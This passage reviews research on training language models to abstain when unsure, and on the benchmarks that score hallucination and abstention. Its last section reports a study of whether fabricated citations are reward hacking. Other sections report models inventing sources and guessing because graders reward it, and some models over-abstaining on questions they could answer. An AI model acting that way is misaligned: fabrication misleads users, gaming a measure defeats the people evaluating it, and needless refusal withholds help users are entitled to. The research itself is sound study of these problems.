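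A group that contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions keeps some of this information. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the group size from 8 to 16 responses did not make the model respond to the threshold.

Removing the division exposes another problem. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 50%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%, so questions with high thresholds can dominate the updates and make training unstable. He and colleagues therefore multiply all the rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ, where b is a setting between 0 and 1. The expected reward for answering becomes

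(1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹ × (p − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so the scaling does not affect whether the model should answer. At a threshold of 90%, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −9 if b is 0. If b is 1, the scores are 0.1 and −0.9.

Their method, called RLEC, works as follows:

1. Draw a threshold for each question. It is 0 in 10% of cases and otherwise a random value up to 90%.
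2. State the threshold in the prompt and tell the model to write "I am not sure" if its confidence is lower.
3. Sample eight responses and give them the scaled rewards.
4. Subtract the group's mean reward, without dividing by the standard deviation, and update the model.
5. Raise b steadily from 0 to 1 over the course of training.

The schedule in step 5 is a compromise. With b fixed at 0, the model learned early to treat thresholds differently, but its abstention rate swung sharply. When b was fixed at 1 instead, the model never learned to distinguish them. Restoring the division by the standard deviation also made the abstention rates for different thresholds nearly identical, which supports the diagnosis.

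The division may not explain every earlier failure. Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, for at least their logic puzzles. If they also used it for the mathematics model that was given its penalty in the prompt, something else must have caused that model's failure, perhaps the dominance of large penalties.

### How well RLEC follows the threshold

He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on an even mix of mathematics problems and the modified HotpotQA questions. They tested them on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science and factual knowledge. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model trained with RLEC raised its average abstention rate from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% set in the strictest prompt. Models trained with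 Explicit Risk Thresholding, a fixed ternary reward or a right-or-wrong reward hardly changed as the threshold rose.

The next table gives results for the larger model, pooled over all test questions. The shortfall is how far accuracy among answered questions falls below the threshold, averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 90%. Accuracy above a threshold counts as a shortfall of zero. At threshold t, a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. For RLCR, a separate rule withheld answers whose stated confidence was below the threshold.

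| | Accuracy at a threshold of 0 | Average shortfall | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 64.0% | 4.5 points | 0.195 |
| RLCR | 64.2% | 2.5 points | 0.236 |
| RLEC | 64.1% | 0.1 points | 0.261 |

With the smaller model, RLEC again had the smaller shortfall (1.3 points against 9.0), but RLCR had the higher score (0.235 against 0.214). On the larger model, the two methods had about the same error rate at equal coverage. RLEC therefore seems no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the accuracy the user gets is closer to the number in the prompt. A developer could probably get part of that advantage with RLCR by adjusting its cut-off on held-out data.

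RLEC also allows finer control over abstention than RLCR. On competition mathematics, He and colleagues raised the threshold one percentage point at a time, up to 95%, and the abstention rate rose fairly smoothly, even beyond the training limit of 90%. RLCR's stated confidences were all multiples of 10%, so moving the cut-off from 82% to 88% would not change which questions the model answers.

The results are much weaker on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, the larger RLEC model answered 8.3% of questions correctly when it had to answer all of them, and its average shortfall was 36.8 points. If its accuracy had stayed at 8.3% at every threshold, the shortfall would have been about 37.5 points, so stricter thresholds did little to make its answers more reliable. Its average score was −0.13, better than RLCR's −0.31 but worse than never answering. The weak results may be partly because the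 training questions tested reasoning and reading, and none relied purely on recalling rare facts. The results also come from only one training run per configuration, so small differences between methods may not hold up.

Training with fixed penalties remains competitive when a developer knows the stakes in advance. On MATH, Mohamadi and colleagues compared their separately trained fixed-penalty models with one model trained in the style of RLCR. The two approaches scored equally when errors carried no penalty, and the fixed-penalty models scored higher at every other penalty, especially the largest.

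### Confidence in single claims

A long answer usually mixes claims the model is likely to get right with guesses. If each claim has a confidence, software can drop or flag the doubtful ones and keep the rest. Suppose a biography contains four claims with confidences of 95%, 80%, 55% and 20%. A single threshold of 75% would keep the first two. Under the earlier example's scoring for hedged answers, hedging scores best between about 38% and 93% confidence, and plain assertion scores best above that. The model would therefore assert the 95% claim, hedge the 80% and 55% claims, and leave out the 20% claim.

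Wu and colleagues tested this on mathematical solutions, where deleting a step would make the rest hard to follow. Their model gives each step a confidence score and a short reason for any doubt, and the interface highlights steps below the user's threshold. Because the training data marked only the final answer as right or wrong, they had to combine the steps' scores into one number before applying the Brier-based reward.

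Multiplying the confidences of the steps hides overconfidence in individual steps. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, which is a good forecast for a wrong solution even though no single step looks doubtful. If the overall confidence is instead the minimum across steps, the model can report 11% only by giving at least one step that confidence. With GPT-5 judging the steps on BeyondAIME, the AUROC for single claims was 0.62 before training, 0.74 after training with the product and 0.79 after training with the minimum.

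The critic could not serve the same purpose because its predictions fell when the model detected a contradiction, but not at the earlier step that caused it.

The minimum rule suits a proof, where one bad step can ruin the result. A biography has no final answer to grade, and a wrong birthplace doesn't make the list of publications wrong. Band and co-authors addressed this kind of text in 2024 with what they called linguistic calibration. They judged a passage by whether it lets a reader make calibrated forecasts about related questions. If a biography gives a 70% chance that someone studied in Vienna, a reader asked where the person studied should give Vienna a 70% probability, and such forecasts should be right 70% of the time. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to include statements of confidence in its text, then used reinforcement learning to reward passages that led a simulated reader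 to good forecasts. The resulting model was about as accurate as versions trained only for factual accuracy, and it was better calibrated.

### Hedging words and internal uncertainty

Most people write "probably" more often than "70%". Yona and colleagues propose that hedges like "probably" should reflect how consistently the model gives the same answer, which they call "faithful uncertainty". The standard applies to each answer separately, so a model that hedges every answer the same way fails it, even if it is calibrated.

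Under faithful wording, a model states its consistent errors with confidence. Yona and colleagues call these honest mistakes, which only more knowledge can fix. RLCR, by contrast, compares confidence with whether the answer is correct, so it can teach the model to lower its confidence on the kinds of question it often gets consistently wrong, though this may not transfer to new subjects.

Leading models still do poorly on this standard. Yona and colleagues list three 2025 attempts to improve them, which use prompting (Liu and co-authors), fine-tuning (Eikema and co-authors) and internal activations (Ji and co-authors). Findings conflict on whether written reasoning helps. Yona and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better. Damani and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mei and co-authors in which reasoning models were overconfident, and sometimes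 became more so as they reasoned longer.

### When a user ignores low confidence

When a model states its confidence, each reader can apply a different threshold to the same answer. A quiz player can use a guess with 15% confidence that a pharmacist should discard. Readers can also see whether an answer only just missed the threshold, which they can't tell from "I don't know". But they still see the doubtful answer, and have to use the stated confidence to decide whether to rely on it.

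With an error penalty of 3, a user of the selective model from the earlier comparison scores 36 by accepting only its 60 answers at 90% confidence. Each of the 40 answers at 15% confidence that the user also accepts lowers the score by 2.4 points on average. Accepting a quarter of these 40 lowers the score to 12, and accepting all of them lowers it to −60. If the user accepts more than three-eighths of them, the score is negative and the user would have done better without the model.

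If the prompt sets a threshold of 75% and the model follows it, the model withholds the 40 weak answers and the score is 36, however careless the user is. But a quiz player using the same application loses the six right answers among them. With a penalty of 0.1 per wrong answer, those 40 answers would have been worth 2.6 points. Users who dislike abstentions can ask for a best guess, which amounts to setting the threshold to 0.

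An application can combine the two by having the model state its confidence and then hiding any answer below a limit. This gives the same protection as abstention, and the operator can adjust the limit without changing the prompt or the model. It suits software that has to either act on an answer or reject it, and services where a mistake could cause serious harm. Showing the confidence score to the reader makes more sense when the reader can check the answer and knows better than the operator how much harm an error would do. The experiments with RLCR and RLEC applied every threshold automatically, so they don't show how often people would disregard a low score.

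## Testing whether a model answers and abstains when it should

A model trained to answer selectively may still abstain on the wrong questions. Counting only its right answers won't show this, so a test has to record wrong answers and abstentions separately.

Researchers mainly use five tests in this work. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience contain short factual questions, while AbstentionBench focuses on questions that a model should decline to answer. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) checks whether the sources that a model cites exist and support its claims. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) contains expert-level academic questions and measures calibration as well as accuracy.

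| Test | Questions | What the grader decides | Headline number |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 4,326 short factual questions | Right, wrong or not attempted | Often accuracy |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 short factual questions | Right, wrong, partly right or not attempted | Right answers minus wrong ones |
| AbstentionBench | 20 datasets, many with unanswerable questions | Whether the model abstained | Share of questions needing an abstention that got one |
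| HalluHard | 950 opening questions, each with two follow-ups | Whether the source exists and supports the claim | Share of claims that fail either check |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 expert-level questions | Right or wrong | Accuracy, with calibration error alongside |

### Short factual questions

SimpleQA's grader counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. Kalai and colleagues note that developers often quote accuracy alone, which SimpleQA's creators did not intend, and give Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example.

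SimpleQA is useful for studying abstention only when the model can't search the web. Fan and colleagues point out that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers 95.1% of the questions correctly. About 3% of the questions are thought to be faulty, so scores can hardly go higher. Without search, the questions are still hard. Yona and colleagues found no leading model that combined high accuracy with few errors on SimpleQA Verified, the revised version.

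### AA-Omniscience in late 2026

AA-Omniscience covers 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. In October 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis replaced the original version with v1.1, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were faulty or ambiguous. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, so the 86% hallucination rate reported for GPT-5.5 applies only to the original test.

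The main measure is the net score. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right, including partial answers. At the start of November 2026, a different model led on each measure in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The words in brackets are settings for how much reasoning the model does.

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
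| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 54 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max), 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon (high), 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly, so its hallucination rate was about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% incorrectly. Fable 5.1 is therefore the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point.

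Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate but is not among the top three on net score. Its net score is at most 46, so its accuracy is at most about 48%. Even at that accuracy, it would score lower than Carbon unless the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about four points. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%.

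Developers also publish results on their own questions. Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview on its internal 100Q-Hard set give a net score of 33. That score can't be ranked with those above because the questions are different.

Some of AA-Omniscience's questions are public, so a model could learn their answers from its training data. When Artificial Analysis launched v1.1, it compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions. The scores had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. If later models learn the public answers, they should score higher on the public questions than on the private ones.

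AA-Omniscience also counts towards the company's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks. According to Artificial Analysis, accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. With these weights, a model's index score can fall when it learns more answers. Suppose Fable 5.1 learned to correctly answer one in every 100 questions that it had previously declined, and its other responses stayed the same. The extra accuracy would add 0.10 points to its index score. But its 22 errors would now be out of 31 questions not answered correctly, instead of 32, so its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71% and subtract 0.11 points. Its index score would therefore fall slightly, even though its net score on AA-Omniscience would rise by a full point.

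### Questions a model should decline

AbstentionBench's main measure, abstention recall, leaves out questions that the model should have answered, so it needs a second measure for over-abstention. The published results are for older models, so they are more useful for identifying the kinds of question that cause trouble than for comparing current models.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training for step-by-step reasoning made models abstain less. Fan and colleagues found that the effect depends on the model. They wrote 350 short questions about art, geography, history, research and science. Some asked about invented artworks or research papers, and others used the same wording to ask about real but obscure ones, such as works in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning than without it, especially on questions about the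 real but obscure items, while DeepSeek's models abstained less with reasoning.

The models also handled invented items better than obscure ones. They often declined to discuss a paper that didn't exist, but gave false details about a real paper that few people had cited. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves enough of a trace in the training data to prompt a guess, while an invented one leaves none. That would fit the circuit Anthropic described in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which recognizing a name suppresses the refusal even when the model lacks the fact. Because of this difference, a test made up only of invented items will make a model look more cautious than it is.

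### Cited answers and the effect of web search

Short questions are easy to grade but unlike much of what people ask. HalluHard has 250 opening questions each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Half of the questions on research papers come from papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half from papers with between 5 and 30. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

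The judge, which is also built from language models, works through each answer on law, research or medicine as follows:

1. It extracts individual claims that come with a source.
2. It searches the web for evidence, in up to five rounds, and opens the full text of selected pages and PDFs.
3. It keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the source exists as described and whether the source supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

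Reading the full text matters because a model can cite a real source for an invented detail. In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but claimed that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

Code rarely comes with citations, so the judge reads each coding response as a whole. It flags any response that installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist, such as an invented software package. The coding figure is therefore a share of responses, while the other three are shares of claims.

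These rates use a broader definition of hallucination than most. A true claim with the wrong source counts as a hallucination, so a rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the claims are false. The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with human annotators on 97% of references and about 88% of content decisions, while two annotators agreed with each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content decisions. That comparison covers only about 120 claims, all from answers to research questions.

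Fan and colleagues ran two of the models with and without web search. The table gives hallucination rates in percent.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | With web search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

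Web search halved Claude's average rate, but nearly all of the improvement came from research papers and medical guidelines. Claude's rate on coding rose slightly, as did GPT-5.2's on law.

Search was better at fixing missing references than unsupported content. On research questions, Claude's reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%, both drops of roughly four-fifths. Unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. A search result is enough to confirm that a paper exists, but checking a detail requires reading the paper. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found.

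Claude's lower rate may be partly due to its choice of sources. It cited more encyclopedia-style pages, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which are harder to read and easier to misreport. Both models date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Hallucination rates also rose in later turns of a conversation on the three subjects with citations, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared. Fan and colleagues argue that a model builds on its earlier mistakes because its input includes the whole conversation each time it responds. In coding, hallucination rates fell in later turns, apparently because the requests narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

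More reasoning did not always help. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44% and 47% at every effort level. Models that reasoned more tended to write longer answers with more references, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

### The calibration error in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam contains questions from nearly 1,000 experts at more than 500 institutions, according to Scale Labs, the research arm of one of the organizations behind it. The prompt requires an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. In mid-2025, every reported accuracy was below 30%, and most models had calibration errors above 70%. For example, a model that answers 20% of the questions correctly and gives 92% confidence for every answer has a calibration error of 72%.

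The benchmark's creators treat a high calibration error as a sign of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues object that it is not a proper measure of hallucination, and give two extreme cases:

- A model that gives only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, has a calibration error of 0, although every answer is false.
- A model that gives only right answers, each with 0% confidence, has a calibration error of 100%, although it never hallucinates.

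No real model behaves like either extreme, and a calibration error above 70% on a test where accuracy is below 30% does show serious overconfidence. Changes in calibration error over time are harder to interpret. A model that claims 90% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of 70% when its accuracy is 20%, and 30% when its accuracy is 60%. The error falls by more than half even though the model is no better at recognizing its own mistakes.

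The grading also penalizes a model for abstaining. Under its instructions, which Artificial Analysis reproduces, the judge marks a response without a final answer as incorrect and records its confidence as 100% if the response doesn't state one. A plain "I don't know" therefore counts as a wrong answer given with 100% confidence.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark in its index with HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions from the same organizations. The company still prompts models to state their confidence, but scores them on the share of right answers.

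### Ten popular benchmarks

Specialized tests may have little influence if the best-known ones still reward guessing. To find out how common that is, Kalai and colleagues looked at four leaderboards in June 2025. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing benchmarks. The other two belong to single benchmarks, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Together they cover ten:

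| Benchmark | What it tests | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | None |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | None |
| MATH (level 5) | Competition mathematics | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Difficult reasoning tasks | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | None |
| IFEval | Following detailed instructions | None intended |
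| SWE-bench | Fixing problems in real software | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real chats | Minimal |

Even WildBench can favor guessing. A language model rates each response from 1 to 10, and its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below an answer with invented facts. This is an inference from the grading instructions, since the researchers did not test how abstentions score.

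Automatic graders can add to the problem. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language models used as judges sometimes accept long but incorrect solutions, even in mathematics. A long wrong answer is then more likely to earn a point than a short one.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. HELM contains many more tests than its main leaderboard shows, including some, such as BBQ, where declining is the right answer. But the ten were influential. Google reported results on several of them for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI has done the same for its own models.

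### The open-rubric experiment

Kalai and colleagues propose rewriting existing benchmarks with open rubrics. In February 2026, they tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They wanted to see whether open rubrics would give a developer a reason to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations, not to rank the models.

The method is a consistency check. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. The system returns the first answer if they agree and replies "I don't know" if they don't.

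The closed-rubric prompt contained only the question, while the open-rubric prompt also included the credit for abstaining, which was 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer. These credits correspond to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table gives scores per 100 questions at penalties of 0 and 1, first for the model alone and then with the check.

| | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
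|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but a developer who looked only at the first column, ordinary accuracy, would reject it because accuracy fell for every model. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the wrong answers per 100 questions, which fell from 28 to 9 for Gemini, 44 to 14 for GPT-5, 47 to 15 for Grok and 30 to 20 for Claude. For all four models, the check raises the total score if each wrong answer is penalized by more than about half a point.

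With an open rubric, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, including 3 and 9. At a penalty of 0, however, the prompt told the model never to abstain, so the system picked the better of the two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. A developer could do the same on an ordinary benchmark and would probably gain accuracy there too. The contrast between the first and third columns therefore comes partly from comparing two versions of the method. The open rubric adds a signal in the prompt that lets one system choose between the two versions.

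As the second column shows, the check improved every model's score with a penalty of 1, even though the prompt never mentioned a penalty. So a hidden penalty is enough to make this method attractive. Stating the penalty also lets the model adjust its own behavior. Without the check, telling the models about the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 18 and Grok's from 2 to 22.

The models did not adjust enough. With one exception, they abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so a system that declined every question would have scored higher. Mohamadi and colleagues found even less adjustment on reasoning problems, where leading models still answered almost everything when told of a 100-point penalty.

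A model's default tendency to decline questions can lower its accuracy. With a closed rubric, Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions and got 37% right. When the prompt told it to guess, it got 46% right, close to GPT-5 and Grok 4.

The same effect reverses the ranking of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. By default, o4-mini leads on accuracy because GPT-5-mini declines to answer most questions. Kalai and colleagues repeated the test with an open rubric that gave no credit for abstaining and told both models to make their best guess.

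| | GPT-5-mini, default | GPT-5-mini, told to guess | o4-mini, default | o4-mini, told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 21.8% | 20.6% | 20.2% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.7% | 76.8% | 79.3% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini now leads by 1.6 percentage points, a small but statistically significant difference. Its default accuracy was lower because it abstained more often, not because it had less knowledge. The extra guesses added 5.8 right answers and 55.9 wrong ones per 100 questions, so only about one in eleven was right. Abstaining on these questions, as GPT-5-mini does by default, scores better at any penalty above about 0.1 per wrong answer.

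### Would different benchmarks change models?

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimize benchmark scores. If so, benchmarks that reward abstention should lead to models that abstain when unsure. Part of this is well supported, since the experiments with ternary rewards showed that models change when the score is itself the training reward.

A benchmark acts less directly, by influencing which methods and models a developer selects. Developers also consider cost, speed and what customers like. The consistency check, for example, needs two answers and a comparison for every question. The open-rubric experiment shows that one method would score better under different rules. This is evidence of an incentive, but the experiment involved no training and did not observe any developer's decisions, so it doesn't show what effect the incentive has.

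It is also unclear whether caution learned from open rubrics would carry over to ordinary use, where prompts rarely state a threshold. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions a penalty and still guess when it doesn't. Kalai and colleagues think it is useful for a model to distinguish the two situations, because it could then guess in an exam without guessing everywhere else. But someone still has to decide what the model should do when the prompt states no penalty.

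Benchmarks can also discourage fabrication without any statement in the prompt. In its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This removes the reward for padding a document with invented details, but an invented answer still scores no worse than an unfinished one.

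AA-Omniscience, which scores abstaining higher than answering wrongly, has counted towards the Intelligence Index, a widely read ranking, since January 2026. Its inclusion offers a first chance to see whether developers respond to such a measure. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a hallucination rate of 50% on the original version, and Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4% on v1.1. The questions changed in between, but a drop that large probably reflects a real change in behavior. Google may have been responding to tests of this kind, or it may have wanted fewer false answers for other reasons.

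## Telling real improvement from a shift towards refusal

A developer who reports half as many false answers may have a better model or only one that answers less often. Withholding 40% of a model's answers at random removes about 40% of both its errors and its right answers. An outsider needs to know how many right answers the new model still gives, and whether the old model could have matched that number, with as few errors, by withholding some of its answers.

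### The curve of errors against correct answers kept

Plotting the old model's results at every possible confidence threshold answers the second question:

1. Make the old model answer every question, and record its confidence in each answer.
2. Sort the answers from most to least confident.
3. Go down the list, counting the right and wrong answers so far.
4. Plot the right answers against the wrong ones.

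Each point on the curve shows the results a user would get at one threshold. Suppose an old model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, and its developer trains two successors that each give only 13 wrong answers. The cautious model gives 47 right answers and abstains on 40 questions. The sharper model gives 55 right answers and abstains on 32.

| Wrong answers per 100 questions | Right answers kept by the old model | Right answers kept by the sharper model |
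|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 27 |
| 5 | 35 | 43 |
| 13 | 47 | 55 |
| 25 | 55 | 58 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 |

Both successors make about two-thirds fewer errors than the old model, but only the sharper model has reached a better curve. With a suitable threshold, the old model could match the cautious model's 47 right answers and 13 wrong ones, so the cautious model has only moved along the old curve. To match the sharper model's 55 right answers, the old model would have to make 25 errors. The old model's AUROC is 0.80, and the sharper model's is 0.88.

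Moving along the curve can still be worthwhile. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the old model scores 20 if it answers everything, and the cautious model scores 34. But filtering the old model's answers would have produced the same gain without any training, so the higher score is not evidence that the cautious model has more knowledge or is better at detecting its errors.

The sharper model still gets 60 questions right when it has to answer them all, so it has learned to rank its answers better and has not learned new facts. New facts would raise both the curve and the number of questions it gets right when it has to answer them all. If two curves cross, neither model is better at every penalty.

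A model trained to abstain usually gives a single point rather than a full curve of error rate against coverage, because there are no answers to score for the questions it declines. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared error rates at equal coverage when they evaluated R-Tuning. The sharper model makes 13 errors on the 68 questions it answers, while the old model would make about 18 on the 68 it is most confident about.

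### What training adds to selection

Two studies from October 2026 tested whether training a model to abstain beats selecting answers from a model that always answers. Zhang and colleagues tested TruthRL on the same models and questions as R-Tuning, and split the error rate among answered questions into parts:

error rate = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here c is the coverage and r₀ is the share of all questions that the original model gets wrong. G_ans measures improvement in answering. To calculate it, take the number of wrong answers that training corrected, subtract the number of right answers it made wrong, and divide by the number of questions answered. G_dis measures how well the trained model chooses which questions to decline, and is the share of declined questions that the original model gets wrong.

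The original Qwen2.5-7B got about 40% of TriviaQA questions wrong. After training with TruthRL's ternary reward, it answered 72.7% of the questions, and 16.2% of those answers were wrong. When the original model was instead filtered by semantic entropy to answer the same share of questions, 22.1% of its answers were wrong. The two methods were about equally good at choosing what to decline, since the original model would have got 86.2% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong, and 86.8% of those the filter declined. TruthRL's error rate was lower because training had corrected a net 6.1% of the answers the model gave.

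The same pattern held on average across all nine combinations of model and question set. G_dis was 84.3% for TruthRL, 84.6% for a filter based on semantic entropy, and 59.5% for a filter based on answer probability. Comparing TruthRL only with the answer-probability filter would have suggested that it abstains better than a filter can, when the semantic entropy filter does about as well.

A ternary reward also rewards right answers, so Zhang and colleagues tried training for accuracy alone. Their method, Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS), trains a model with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then filters its answers. The table gives the average error rate among answered questions at the coverage TruthRL reaches with an abstention reward of 0.

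| Method | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| TruthRL | 26.9% |
| Original model, filtered by semantic entropy | 31.3% |
| Original model, filtered by a probe | 31.5% |
| TAPS, filtered by semantic entropy | 27.4% |
| TAPS, filtered by a probe | 26.0% |

Across 27 comparisons covering three abstention rewards, TAPS with a probe had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17, and its error rate was 1.5 points lower on average over all 27. That lead came from Qwen3-8B, where the gap was 5.1 points. On the other two models, TAPS was 0.3 points worse on average. The two methods are therefore close in accuracy. TAPS also keeps a filter's adjustable threshold, whereas raising TruthRL's abstention reward from −1 to −0.9 made coverage drop abruptly, and further increases had little consistent effect.

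Accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, particularly in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe refitted on the trained model's activations held up much better, so developers should not assume that a filter built for the old model will work on the new one.

Terven and colleagues compared their selector, a copy of Qwen3-14B with a small set of added weights, with four reinforcement learning variants that trained the model itself to abstain. They tested everything at confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%, which the reinforcement learning runs had not used. The scoring rule is the same as in the RLEC comparison, so always abstaining scores 0. The table gives averages over both thresholds on 2,000 TriviaQA questions.

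| Method | Coverage | Wrong among answered | Score per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.9 |
| Calibrated P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.4 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.2 |

Most of the selector's extra coverage came at the 85% threshold, where the P(True) filter released only two answers. The 65% threshold allows a fairer comparison, because coverage was nearly equal, at 40% for the filter and 41% for the selector. At that threshold, the share of wrong answers was 23.0% for the filter and 16.2% for the selector, so the selector is on a better curve. Refitting the filter on the selector's 8,000 graded training answers did not improve the filter's score, so the selector must have learned something about the questions and answers that rescaling P(True) can't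 provide.

The reinforcement learning results are less informative. Terven and colleagues varied the size of the comparison groups, the mix of thresholds and whether the reward followed the threshold, but none of these changes had a clear effect across three training runs. Each run used only 504 questions, so longer training might have done better. Even so, the twelve runs took 23.7 hours in total, compared with 1.9 hours for three selectors.

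Zhang and colleagues trained for longer, on 5,000 to 10,000 questions per model and dataset, and their results are the stronger evidence that a good filter can match trained abstention on short factual questions. Trained abstention remains useful where nobody will run a filter, because the model declines by itself. A developer who claims a further benefit should show that trained abstention beats an accuracy-trained model with a good filter.

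### Missing knowledge or a habit of answering

Selection does not explain why the model produces false answers at all. It may lack the fact, or training may have taught it to answer regardless. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tries to separate these causes. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to track, for example by supplying many citations that nobody checks.

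Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model. The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic papers and medicine, with equal numbers of three kinds:

- requests for well-known real works
- requests for obscure real works, which other works had cited between 2 and 49 times
- unanswerable requests, for works that do not exist

A model is unlikely to have memorized an obscure work and can't have memorized a nonexistent one. Naboulsi argues that the model should behave similarly on both if missing knowledge alone causes fabrication, but differently if training rewards fabrication. Naboulsi predicted that later training stages would increase fabrication most on obscure works.

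The main experiment used 12 checkpoints, or saved versions, from three model families. Each family had a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, a version after preference training, and the final release. On obscure works, the estimated share of responses with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in final releases. Most of the increase had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

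Fabrication was predicted to increase mainly on obscure works, but the results did not show this. With each stage, the odds of fabrication grew 1.09 times as fast for obscure works as for well-known ones (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21), and adding three checkpoints changed the figure to 0.93. The odds grew more slowly for unanswerable requests than for either kind of real work. This could mean that models treat obscure and nonexistent works differently, as Fan and colleagues also found. However, Naboulsi notes that fabrication on unanswerable requests started high and had less room to rise.

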